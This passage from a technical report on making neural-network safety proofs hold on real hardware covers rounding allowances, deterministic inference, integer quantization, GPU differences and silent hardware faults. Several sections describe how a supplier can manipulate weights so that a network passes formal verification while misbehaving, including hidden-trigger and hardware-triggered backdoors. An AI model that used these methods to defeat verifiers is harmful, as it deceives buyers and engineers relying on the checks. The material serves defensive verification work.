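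Another option is to translate the network into a C program and give it to a general software verifier, which analyzes the floating-point operations as the program specifies them. This comes closest to verifying the deployed network, but the tools rarely finish. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 375 in its best configuration, of which 299 were counterexamples and only 76 were proofs. It also reported 69 violations that did not exist. ESBMC, without special models of the mathematical functions, made no mistakes but reached an answer on only 162 tasks. PeSCo reported between 10 and 27 false properties as true in each configuration, so a tool that reasons about floating-point code can still produce a false proof.

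A proof about C code also assumes that the compiled program performs operations in the order written in the source. If the compiler rearranges the additions, the proof no longer applies.

### How often ordinary networks break their proofs

Murray tested whether rounding causes false certificates in networks that nobody has manipulated. The experiments used the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness and works in exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

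The three float32 models classify MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST clothing images and CIFAR-10 photographs. Murray first looked for false certificates at any distance, using inputs between a test image and the point where the model's answer changes. Murray collected 30 per model, all at the tiny distances reported earlier. These distances grow with the rounding error, and with the same models in float16 they ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009.

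For each test image that the certifier had approved at the model's standard distance, a second search looked within that distance for another valid 8-bit image that the float32 network would classify differently. A user would want to know whether such images exist. The standard distance is 0.3 for the digits, 0.25 for the clothing and 0.141 for the photographs. These are straight-line (Euclidean) distances over all pixels together, unlike the per-pixel limits in the MIPVerify experiments. An attack program made five attempts of 200 steps for each test image and found no such image for any of the three models.

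Rounding errors can refute a certificate only if the errors in the two margins together exceed the amount by which the image passed the check plus the amount by which the certifier overestimated the drop in the margin. In a normally trained float32 model, the errors are far too small to do this for most images.

Murray then added large constants near the end of the network. These constants cancel in exact arithmetic, but on the device they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The certifier's result hardly changes because the constants do not affect its estimate of the network's sensitivity.

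| Model | Refuted at the standard distance, ordinary weights | Refuted, manipulated weights | Share of certified images refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers could be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples. An accuracy test would not have raised suspicion, because the manipulated digit model scored 98.33%, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the other two models each lost less than two percentage points.

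The zeros apply to fully connected networks in float32, running on a CPU with standard rounding. Murray ran the models in a simple NumPy program instead of TensorFlow, because TensorFlow replaces subnormal float32 numbers with zero and has no supported way to turn this off. A GPU running convolutions in TF32 is further from the tested conditions. TF32 keeps about as many digits of each input as float16, so its rounding errors can be thousands of times larger than those of float32. The second search did not cover float16 at the standard distances, and its result should not be extended to TF32 either.

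### Trusted and untrusted suppliers

These experiments support different policies depending on who controlled the weights. If a company trained the model itself, or trusts the supplier and can confirm that the file is unchanged, a proof about the exact-arithmetic network is useful evidence for a float32 deployment, because nobody has tried to make the rounding errors large. The engineer still needs to compare the errors on the device with the spare margin, which is the purpose of the 0.02 rounding allowance in the invented factory classifier. An image that barely passed the check deserves less confidence than one that passed easily.

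The same proof does not protect a buyer against a deliberate attack by an untrusted supplier, who can run the same public verifier before delivery and adjust the weights until the network passes. The buyer should therefore accept only a proof that covers the deployed network, including its number format and every order of addition the device might use. Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations a verifier's results apply to, and the buyer can make that statement a condition of purchase.

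If no such proof is available, some easier checks can expose a crude manipulation. One is to run ordinary inputs in both float32 and float64 and compare the scores. This would expose Murray's manipulated models, because their rounding errors were much larger than normal. It would not expose Zombori's backdoor, which does nothing until the trigger pixel appears, and it could miss a network that reacts only to an order of addition that the engineer did not try. Some backdoors respond only to particular hardware, so the comparison should at least include the deployed device at the batch size it uses.

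Looking for suspiciously large weights is an even weaker check. Zombori and colleagues spread their large numbers over 20 or 50 layers so no single weight stood out, and MIPVerify still missed the hidden behavior in nearly every case. Adding small random noise to the weights before verification also defeated this version of the attack, but the researchers expect other numerical attacks are possible. A buyer who has the training data and enough computing power can avoid the problem by retraining the model from scratch and verifying that copy.

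## Making the proof hold on the device

To make a proof hold for the deployed network, engineers can subtract a rounding allowance from the margin, force the device to add in a fixed order, replace floating-point numbers with integers, or verify the program that runs on the device. Each method has drawbacks and relies on assumptions that belong in the assumption record.

### Subtracting a rounding allowance

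The ordinary robustness certificate checks that the margin exceeds L × ε, where ε is the certified distance and L bounds how much the exact-arithmetic network's margin can change per unit of distance. The deployed network has no such bound, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs. Murray therefore keeps the exact-arithmetic L and bounds the effect of rounding separately.

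Let x be the certified input and x′ any input within ε of it. Write m for the exact margin and m̂ for the margin that the device's arithmetic produces. The answer cannot change if m̂(x′) is positive for every x′, and three steps give a lower bound for it:

1. Rounding shifts the margin by at most E_ball anywhere within ε of x, so m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball.
2. The exact margin falls by at most Lε between x and x′, so m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε.
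3. Engineers observe m̂(x) and not m(x). Rounding shifts the margin at x itself by at most E_ctr, so m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_ctr.

Combining the steps gives the condition for a certificate:

m̂(x) − Lε − E_ctr − E_ball > 0

The proof must hold for every competing class. At ε = 0.19, the toy screening model had a margin of 0.05 left for rounding error. A hand calculation bounds the two rounding terms at a total of about 0.003 even in float16, so the model's certificate still holds on a float16 device.

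A real network needs a systematic bound on rounding error. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ in float32 and 2⁻¹¹ in float16. In a sum of n products, each product goes through at most n roundings, one in the multiplication and at most n − 1 in the additions. Each rounding multiplies the product's contribution by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u. The error in the total is therefore at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny term for subnormal numbers.

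The order of addition determines which products go through the most roundings, but no product goes through more than n, so the bound holds for any order. For the earlier example of 2²⁴, −2²⁴, 1 and 1, the bound allows an error of about 8 around the exact sum of 2, which covers the results 0, 1 and 2 that different orders produced. Murray also checked the theory with a proof assistant, though that version assumes addition from left to right and relies on a standard textbook result for other orders.

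The calculation then goes layer by layer. The error leaving a layer is at most the incoming error times the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, plus the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers it handles. The certifier also checks that no number can overflow at any layer, because the error formula does not apply if one does.

The bound depends heavily on the number format, which sets u. The first layer of Murray's CIFAR-10 model adds 3,072 products. In float32, the factor (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 for that layer is about 0.0002. In float16, it is about 3.5, so the error allowance is several times larger than the numbers it applies to. Murray's certifier approved no inputs in float16. Because the bound depends on the format, a float32 certificate also does not cover convolutions in TF32.

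### What the allowance costs

The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly and the tool also certified. For ERAN, the float32 column uses GPUPoly's single-precision analysis.

| Model | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
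| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

Every image model loses three points or less to the allowance except CIFAR-10, which loses more than half of its certificates. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image, treated as a vector, is about 207 times as long as the certified distance, which is the amount of disturbance the proof has to cover. The ratio is only 35 for the 62-class EMNIST model, which reads handwritten characters. That model has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 model and loses less than one point, so network size does not explain the CIFAR-10 loss.

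Engineers can recover some of the loss by running each test image in both float32 and float64 before deployment. The difference between the two results measures the float32 error at that image and replaces most of the worst-case estimate in E_ctr. E_ball remains a calculated bound because nobody can run every image within ε. However, the float64 run also shows how large the numbers inside the network get, which tightens that bound. Engineers can do this on a workstation even if the device adds numbers in a different order, because E_ball covers every order.

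ERAN does worse in float32 because GPUPoly works backwards through the network and widens each product to account for rounding, and this widening accumulates across the network's width and depth. Murray also tried a more generous variant that ignores most of the rounding in the additions, so it is not a sound float32 verifier. It reached 96.73% on MNIST but only 3.00% on CIFAR-10. The comparison already favors ERAN, because ERAN had to certify a smaller region around each image. Murray's check was also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 milliseconds or more on a data-center GPU.

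In float64, neither tool lost any certificates to rounding. A component small enough to run in float64 on its device can therefore avoid almost all of this loss, though many accelerators run float64 slowly or not at all.

The new check also protects a buyer against the manipulated networks described earlier. Their hidden constants inflate both the rounding errors and the allowance, and the certifier approved none of the refuted images. It rejected every false certificate that Murray's searches had found for the ordinary models, too.

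The theory covers only layers that compute plain weighted sums, followed by functions that introduce no rounding of their own. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, qualifies, but sigmoid and tanh do not. Murray expects convolutions to fit, but tested only fully connected networks. The theory does not cover operations that a compiler has fused together, special accelerator kernels or reduced-precision hardware. Winograd convolution, for example, is excluded because it transforms the inputs before multiplying, which makes it a different calculation rather than a reordering of the same sum. Certificates need slightly larger constants for processors that replace subnormal numbers with zero, but a certificate with those constants is also valid for processors that don't. The certifier is an ordinary Python program that has not been proved correct.

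### Fixing the order of addition

An allowance for every possible order of addition is pessimistic if the device only uses one. Engineers can instead fix the order and prove the property for it. Most work on fixed orders has been on large language models, whose servers combine requests from many users into batches. The batch size changes with the load, which changes how the server's GPU kernels (the programs that carry out single operations on a GPU) split their sums. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which identified this variation as the main reason that language models give different answers to the same prompt.

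Thinking Machines released *batch-invariant* kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. The serving engines vLLM and SGLang adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that in 50 trials with a small language model, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while its deterministic mode always produced one.

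When a batch is small, a GPU normally splits one long sum among many processing units and combines the partial sums. The best number of pieces depends on the batch, so batch-invariant kernels cannot choose it freely, which makes them slower. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a 63% loss of speed in matrix multiplication. A single request needing repeatable output also slowed every other request in the batch, and throughput for 11 requests fell from 931 to 415 tokens (word fragments) per second.

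Newer methods have cut the cost sharply:

| Method | How it keeps the order fixed | Cost compared with the normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels, 2025 | One order for all batch sizes | 61.5% slowdown |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | Same approach, better integrated | 34.35% average slowdown |
| BlockLock, 2026 | Keeps the shape of the batch constant | 5.4–6.9% more latency |
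| Detent, 2026 | Fixes the engine's choice among fast kernels | 4–17% more time per token |

The figures come from different models and workloads, so they only show the trend. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubles latency. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes, with the largest gaps in overloaded runs. They observed that many fast kernels already keep a fixed order once the engine has selected them. The engine selects kernels based on the batch, so Detent fixes the few values that the selection depends on. Engineers must tune those values for the expected traffic. One model took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic.

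Gond and colleagues' system instead generates text at full speed, recomputes it in blocks of a fixed shape, and removes any text that doesn't match the recomputed version before the user sees it. The overhead falls mainly on requests that need repeatable output.

Repeatability matters for test results as well as proofs. Xin and colleagues ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through SGLang's normal mode at three load levels. The final answer varied with the load on 33 problems for one model and 16 for another, though overall accuracy barely changed. Some answers from a safety test on a quiet server may therefore differ on a busy one.

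Fixing the order of operations makes the outputs repeatable but not more accurate. The same rounding error occurs every time, and a proof still has to account for it. A verifier can do that with interval arithmetic that uses the device's number format and order of operations, as described in the previous section, but this requires the exact order.

A fixed order of addition also does not carry over to other hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that software controls how a GPU combines large blocks of a sum, but the matrix units add up the smallest blocks in an order built into the chip, which differs between generations. Matching results across different chips would also require them to round in the same way, and according to *CertiSum* (2026) they do not in low-precision floating point. Xin and colleagues therefore promise matching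 outputs only within one deployment, with the same model and settings.

### Replacing floating-point numbers with integers

Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided the running total never overflows its storage. Engineers can check that condition in advance. In the common XNNPACK library, 8-bit weights lie between −127 and 127 and inputs between −128 and 127, so no product is larger than 16,256 in absolute value. A 32-bit total can hold 131,072 such products without overflowing, far more than ordinary image networks add up at once.

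*INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reports tests of image classifiers on Raspberry Pi computers. When a small classifier ran in float32 on the same chip, changing only the software backend changed the output bits on all 1,000 test images, although no predicted class changed. With 8-bit integers, the outputs were bit-identical. The researchers then ran two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, on two generations of ARM processor. All outputs for 500 images matched bit for bit, as did every intermediate value on the 50 images they examined in full. Timing suggests that the two processors used different instructions, but the researchers did not record these directly.

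Storing values as integers does not guarantee that the proof holds on the device, because some processors clip intermediate results. An older instruction on Intel-type processors adds two products and limits the sum to 32,767. If the products are 18,000, 18,900, −18,000 and 0, adding the first two gives 36,900, which the processor clips to 32,767, and the final total is 14,767. If the processor pairs the first product with the third instead, no sum exceeds the limit and the total is 18,900, which is correct. Newer Intel-type processors have an instruction that avoids the problem by adding directly into 32 bits. The assumption record should therefore name the instruction or processor feature, because "8-bit integers" is too vague.

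The main drawback of converting a network to 8-bit integers is that its behavior changes noticeably. In Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra's tests, the predicted class differed from the float32 version's on 8.0% of images for MobileNetV2 and 6.8% for ResNet50V2. Not all of these changes are mistakes, since the float32 network is sometimes wrong too, but they are far too common for an engineer to assume that a result for the float32 network still applies. The integer versions did run 2.7 and 5 times as fast on the newer processor.

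Engineers can verify the integer network directly. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that, for properties written as linear inequalities, this problem is in NP, the same complexity class as verification in exact arithmetic. Rounding therefore does not make the worst case fundamentally harder, although practical tools for integer networks are less mature.

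Alternatively, engineers can keep the existing proof and bound the difference between the outputs of the original and converted networks. If no score moves by more than B anywhere in the region, a proof with a margin of more than 2B still holds. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) computes such bounds for ReLU networks, accounting for the rounding and clipping that conversion introduces. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, its bounds were about 70–85% narrower on average than those of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, for the two smallest input regions tested. QEBVerif's bounds were narrower for larger regions, so engineers may want to try both.

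Wider integers keep the network closer to the original. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, stores weights with about 19 bits and runs whole language models without floating-point numbers. A small model gave bit-identical scores on an Apple and an AMD processor. Its top choice matched the floating-point version's at 509 of 512 positions in a test text, and the three exceptions were near-ties. Karim warns that reproducible results also require the software to fix the integer widths, the rounding rule, the behavior on overflow and the order of operations such as shifts. The method needs a lot of memory (427 GB for a model with 107 billion weights), and Karim claims no speed advantage over ordinary floating-point software.

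### Verifying the code itself

The last option is to analyze the network's C code with the software verifiers introduced in the previous section, which need no separate rounding allowance. Manino and colleagues ran eight of these tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 tasks that range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program contains a property to check, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance because they had either built the task around it or tried every possible input.

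The SoftSign function shows what such a tool can catch. The program computes x / (1 + |x|) in float32 and includes this check:

`if (x2 >= x1) assert(softsign(x2) >= softsign(x1));`

The failure at x₁ = 15 and x₂ ≈ 15.00000286 comes from rounding in the denominator, 1 + |x|. For x₁, the denominator is exactly 16. For x₂, it should be about 16.00000286, but float32 numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the processor rounds it up to about 16.00000381. From x₁ to x₂, the denominator therefore grows proportionally more than the numerator, and the result drops.

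On average, the eight tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases, an incorrect one in 3%, and no answer in the rest. Roughly one in five of the answers they did give was therefore wrong. Manino and colleagues conclude that existing tools cannot reliably check more than one layer at a time.

The C language does not specify the exact results of mathematical library functions such as the exponential, so a verifier has to rely on assumptions about them. The researchers supplied the source code of two such libraries, but the verification results hardly improved. Large networks are also difficult to verify, because reasoning about every rounding quickly takes too much computation.

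The tools are improving. An earlier version of the benchmark led to large gains between 2023 and 2024, and the new version has been part of the annual software-verification competition since the 2026 edition. For now, code verification is most useful for small pieces of a network. A function with a single float32 input has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. If the tests run the compiled program on the device, the result also covers the effects of the compiler and the mathematical library.

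### Choosing a method

A small controller, such as a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, can support the strongest guarantee. Integer arithmetic is a good default if the processor adds without clipping, because the order of addition then doesn't affect the result and existing tools can bound the conversion error. If the integer network is too inaccurate, the engineers can run it in float32 or float64 and subtract an allowance for rounding error. They should also test single-input functions on every possible input and try a code verifier on the rest, but treat a "safe" verdict as supporting evidence unless a second tool confirms it.

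For a vision network with a robustness certificate, the rounding allowance is the most practical choice, provided the network runs in true float32 and uses only operations that the theory covers. Measurements are worth the extra effort when inputs are large compared with the certified distance, as with CIFAR-10. Most production vision networks are too large or too complex for such a certificate, so their safety results come from testing. Running them with 8-bit integers can keep the outputs identical across a fleet of suitable ARM devices. Engineers must then test the integer version, since results for the float32 original do not carry over.

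No available method proves a useful safety property of a whole large language model, so the safety result is again a test result. Fixing the order of addition lets engineers repeat that test exactly and investigate a failure without the server's load changing the answer. The newest methods for doing this slow the model by a few percent to less than 20%, which is acceptable for many safety-related uses. If the operator changes the GPU or the serving software, the results are no longer guaranteed to repeat exactly, and the engineers need to run the test again. Exact integer arithmetic could remove the dependence on the GPU, but it has a much shorter record of use.

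## Moving the component to a different processor

Engineers move a component to another processor when a chip goes out of production or a cheaper one becomes available. Even if the weights, the code and the number format stay the same, the last digits of the outputs usually change.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same calculation producing different results on two GPUs. It uses a 100 × 100 matrix in which every entry is 0.01, so the squared entries should sum to 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. Nvidia's A100 computes the sum as 0.99999994 and the newer H100 as 0.99999905. Float32 cannot store 0.01 exactly, and 0.99999994 is the closest float32 result for the number it stores instead. The H100's result is 15 float32 steps lower, so the newer chip is less accurate in this case.

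### Why the results differ

The two GPUs run different kernels. A GPU library contains many kernels for matrix multiplication, and each groups the sums differently. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the library selects a kernel according to the chip and the shape of the matrices, so two chips may run different ones. They multiplied matrices of seven shapes in float32 on an A100, an L40S and an H100. No shape gave identical bits on all three. Some pairs of GPUs matched on some shapes, but only because the library selected the same kernel for both.

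Other software uses autotuning, which times several candidate settings on the machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on the three GPUs, it selected the same settings on every GPU for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the selected settings for one of the nine shapes.

Autotuning was already a known problem in 2023. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) studied a version of TensorFlow that timed each convolution algorithm once, just before the first prediction, and used the fastest. Other traffic in the computer could therefore change which algorithm it used. They restarted the same model 33 times on one Nvidia P100 and got four different outputs for the same image.

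On ordinary CPUs, the main cause of differing results was the width of the vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The number of cores also mattered. With 16 or more cores, each core's share of the work was too small for the wide instructions, and all but the oldest Intel chips in the test gave identical results. An assumption record that names the processor family but not the core count is therefore incomplete.

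The ordinary fused multiply-add instruction gives the same bits on every generation of Nvidia GPU, unlike the GPUs' matrix units. Cooper and colleagues used it to write fixed-order kernels whose results matched on all three GPUs. They also found that PyTorch's switch for turning off TF32 has no effect on kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU programming, so engineers have to set the precision inside each of those kernels.

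### How often a classifier changes its answer

Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 64 CPUs and 11 GPUs. The same model, given the same image, produced up to 26 different sets of output scores, and each GPU produced a set of its own. The predicted class rarely changed, so an accuracy test would not have revealed these differences. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such differences in output to identify the system running a language model.

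The slides by Schlögl and colleagues compare a classifier's outputs for two inputs on two Intel processors and an AMD processor. For the first input, the output was "Shirt" on all three, and the confidence differed only in the eighth decimal place. The second input came from a search for near-ties. The output was "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and "Coat" with a confidence of 0.49999996 on the AMD processor.

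An answer changes only if switching processors shifts the margin by more than its own size. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) applies the same rule to medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless unless it changes the leading class. In the float32 matrix test by Cooper and colleagues, the largest differences were at most five millionths of the size of the outputs. A whole network can amplify such differences. The invented factory classifier's rounding allowance of 0.02 leaves ample room for this, but the engineers still have to show that the new chip stays within it.

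In testing, the classifier missed 18 of 12,000 obstacle images. A new processor can change that count only through images whose scores are very close to the braking threshold of 0.40. Engineers can rerun the stored images on the new processor and count the decisions that changed. If no score moved by more than 0.00001 and no image scored within 0.00001 of the threshold, the original count still holds for those images.

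### Language models on different GPUs

Language models are much more sensitive to a change of processor. They generate text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and therefore the rest of the answer. Language models also commonly run in bfloat16, where rounding errors are large.

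*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. Each model ran in 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The models always output the most likely next token, so every configuration would have produced the same text if there were no rounding.

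In one example, a model on one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Each figure in the table is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of a model's accuracy over the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
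| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives near-ties more chances to occur. The 9.15-point deviation on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30 and each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points in bfloat16 and 0.12 in float32.

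Most of the change doesn't show up in the average. In bfloat16, more than 90% of that model's MATH500 answers differed in wording between configurations, compared with 2.2% in float32.

Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with three models and four benchmarks on three GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. In bfloat16, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of the problems in each test. When the software kept the weights in bfloat16 but calculated in float32, this happened for at most 0.51% of the problems in any test.

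They also explain these rates with a simple model. Call the gap between the two best tokens g and the amount by which a change of GPU shifts that gap Δ. Both are differences between logarithms of probabilities, so a gap of 0.1 means that the best token is about 11% more likely than the runner-up. The token flips if the shift is larger than the gap and goes in the wrong direction, which it does about half the time. If p is the chance of a flip at one token, the chance that an answer of L tokens changes somewhere is

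1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

For small values of x, the share of tokens with a gap below x between the two highest-scoring candidates is roughly 0.1x (the measured factor ranged from 0.06 to 0.17). In bfloat16, the median shift in this gap between GPUs was 0.063, so the chance of a given token changing is p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003. A 300-token answer therefore has about a 61% chance of changing. In float32, the shift was about 0.00002 for the closest pair of GPUs, which reduces that chance to about 0.03%. Cutting the rounding error by a factor of ten cuts the number of changed tokens by the same factor, but only exact agreement between the processors eliminates the changes.

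Different text isn't necessarily worse, but in a safety test the change may make a harmful answer appear or disappear. Yuan and colleagues recommend running each problem several times with random sampling and reporting the spread, or using float32 if each problem will be run only once. Passing a test by a narrow margin on one GPU is weak evidence that the component will pass on another.

Comparisons between GPUs can also go wrong when the prompts differ. The prompt template of one Llama model contains the current date. Cooper and colleagues found that when a test ran past midnight, the change of date made up to 37.6% of the answers appear to depend on the GPU.

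### Backdoors that respond to the processor

Near-ties, where a classifier scores two classes almost equally, are normally rare and fall on random inputs, but an attacker who can alter the weights can create one on purpose. Möller and colleagues adjusted image classifiers so that one chosen image lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. Tiny differences between two GPUs then determined which class the classifier chose. The digit classifier by Szász and colleagues is likewise triggered by the environment rather than the image.

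The researchers used five Nvidia platforms: an H100, an A100, an A100 divided into virtual GPUs, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. They attacked three common vision models (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer) 100 times for each pair of platforms, using a new random image each time. The average success rates in float32 were between 94% and 100%, except for ResNet-18 on the whole and divided A100s, where the results were bit-identical and there was no difference to exploit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

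The attack is narrower than that of Szász and colleagues, which affected almost every image. It worked more than half the time for up to four chosen images in one model, but not for larger sets. However, an attacker can make the wrong answer appear on one GPU but on none of the other platforms. This succeeded in more than 90% of attempts for most combinations of model and GPU, and in 64% to 69% for the Vision Transformer on three of the GPUs.

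Higher precision is no defense here, because the attacker moves the image as close to the boundary as the format requires. Möller and colleagues tested several others:

| Defense | Backdoors that still worked | Effect on the safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the batch size | Near 100%, 50%, 20% or 0%, depending on the model and GPUs | A proof must allow for the new order of addition |
| Running parts of the model in a shorter format | About 25% (Vision Transformer), 20% (EfficientNet), 10% (ResNet) | Rounding errors grow |
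| Adding tiny noise to the input | Most, until the noise exceeded about 1,000 steps of the number format | Noise uses up part of the certified distance |
| One step of further training | 5.98% (Vision Transformer), 0.34% (ResNet), 0% (EfficientNet) | The weights change, so the result no longer applies |

Changing the batch size is unreliable because the user cannot know which of the four outcomes applies. Fine-tuning, or further training, on clean data works far better. After three steps, at most 0.62% of the backdoors remained in any model.

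Fine-tuning a model to remove a possible backdoor produces a new model. Proofs and test results for the old weights do not cover it, even if its accuracy looks the same. A buyer who wants this protection should therefore fine-tune before verifying. A buyer who has already verified the model can keep that result or remove the possible backdoor, but must pay for a second verification to have both.

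A robustness certificate gives some protection against the attack, which needs an image with a margin of almost zero. Such an image cannot pass the robustness check at any useful distance. But certificates cover only the images that the engineers checked, so an attacker will choose an image outside that set.

### Processors that compute wrongly

A defective processor can return a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021, Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* described a CPU fault that made rows disappear from a database. Tracing such a fault can take months.

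A proof for the deployed network does not cover faulty circuits, because it allows only for correct rounding and a faulty circuit can be wrong by any amount. In the toy screening model, the input (0.2, 0.1) gives a recall score of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and a clear score of −0.3. If the processor flips the sign of the first product, the recall score becomes −0.5, which is below the clear score, so the model clears the patient. Integer arithmetic and a fixed order of addition would not prevent this error.

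Errors of this size do occur. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU at ByteDance. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that only a minority of the resulting errors were confined to a single bit. According to *FLARE* (2026), networks often tolerate errors in the last bits of a number, but errors in the sign or the leading bits can badly reduce accuracy.

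A hardware fault can make an image classifier give wrong predictions while it appears to run normally. In one run of the proton-beam test in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), the first 61 predictions were correct. The next 39 were all "bird", although none of the images contained a bird. The predictions kept arriving every 23–24 milliseconds, and the operating system logged no error. The beam was meant to cause faults, so the test doesn't measure how often they happen in normal use.

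The best evidence on how often processors silently produce wrong results comes from large data centers. Meta (2025) puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical rate of one per million for bit flips caused by radiation. Lei and colleagues found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Meta's training runs on 16,000 GPUs, where hardware failed every 2.78 hours and silent corruption caused 1.4% of the failures. That works out to one incident per 3.2 million GPU-hours, which is close to ByteDance's rate.

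One incident per 1.9 million hours is one in more than 200 years for a single GPU, which the owner of one machine might ignore but a manufacturer with thousands of vehicles cannot. All the faults that Lei and colleagues confirmed came from lasting defects and recurred on the same GPU, so most devices will work correctly and a few will produce errors repeatedly. These rates come from GPUs under heavy load in data centers, and the rates for chips in vehicles or clinics may be higher or lower.

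Many faults don't show up when a chip is tested before installation. In a study of 23 defective GPUs by Zheng and colleagues, only 25% of the faults showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year after it. Some GPUs failed only with particular operations or ranges of numbers, while temperature readings and the memory's error counters looked normal. Standard synthetic tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. In a study by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's own diagnostics caught two of eight defective devices, though these were hard cases that had already passed screening.

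A new type of processor can also introduce new faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta added AMD GPUs to a fleet that had used only Nvidia's, its engineers had to fix several problems, including silent corruption. They checked that models trained on both brands reached the same training loss to within 0.3%. That check is sensible for training but far too coarse to support a safety result for individual predictions.

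Operators therefore keep testing processors during use. Meta runs directed tests on its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days and shorter ones alongside normal work. Lei and colleagues check matrix multiplications as they run. If C = AB, the sum of each row of C must equal the corresponding row of A multiplied by the vector of row sums of B. Checking this takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. Rounding also makes the two sides differ slightly, so they add up the checksums in float32 and repeat only the suspicious calculations. Checking a sample of the operations this way, together with their other checks, slowed training by 0.86%.

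A safety-critical component can also run on two processors and compare the results. If both are the same model of chip and the order of addition is fixed, working processors agree in every bit, so any difference indicates a fault or a software bug. Two different chips are less likely to share a design flaw, but the comparison then needs a tolerance for rounding. One of the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined was wrong by less than 0.001, and a generous tolerance would miss an error that small.

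## Updating libraries, compilers and input-processing code

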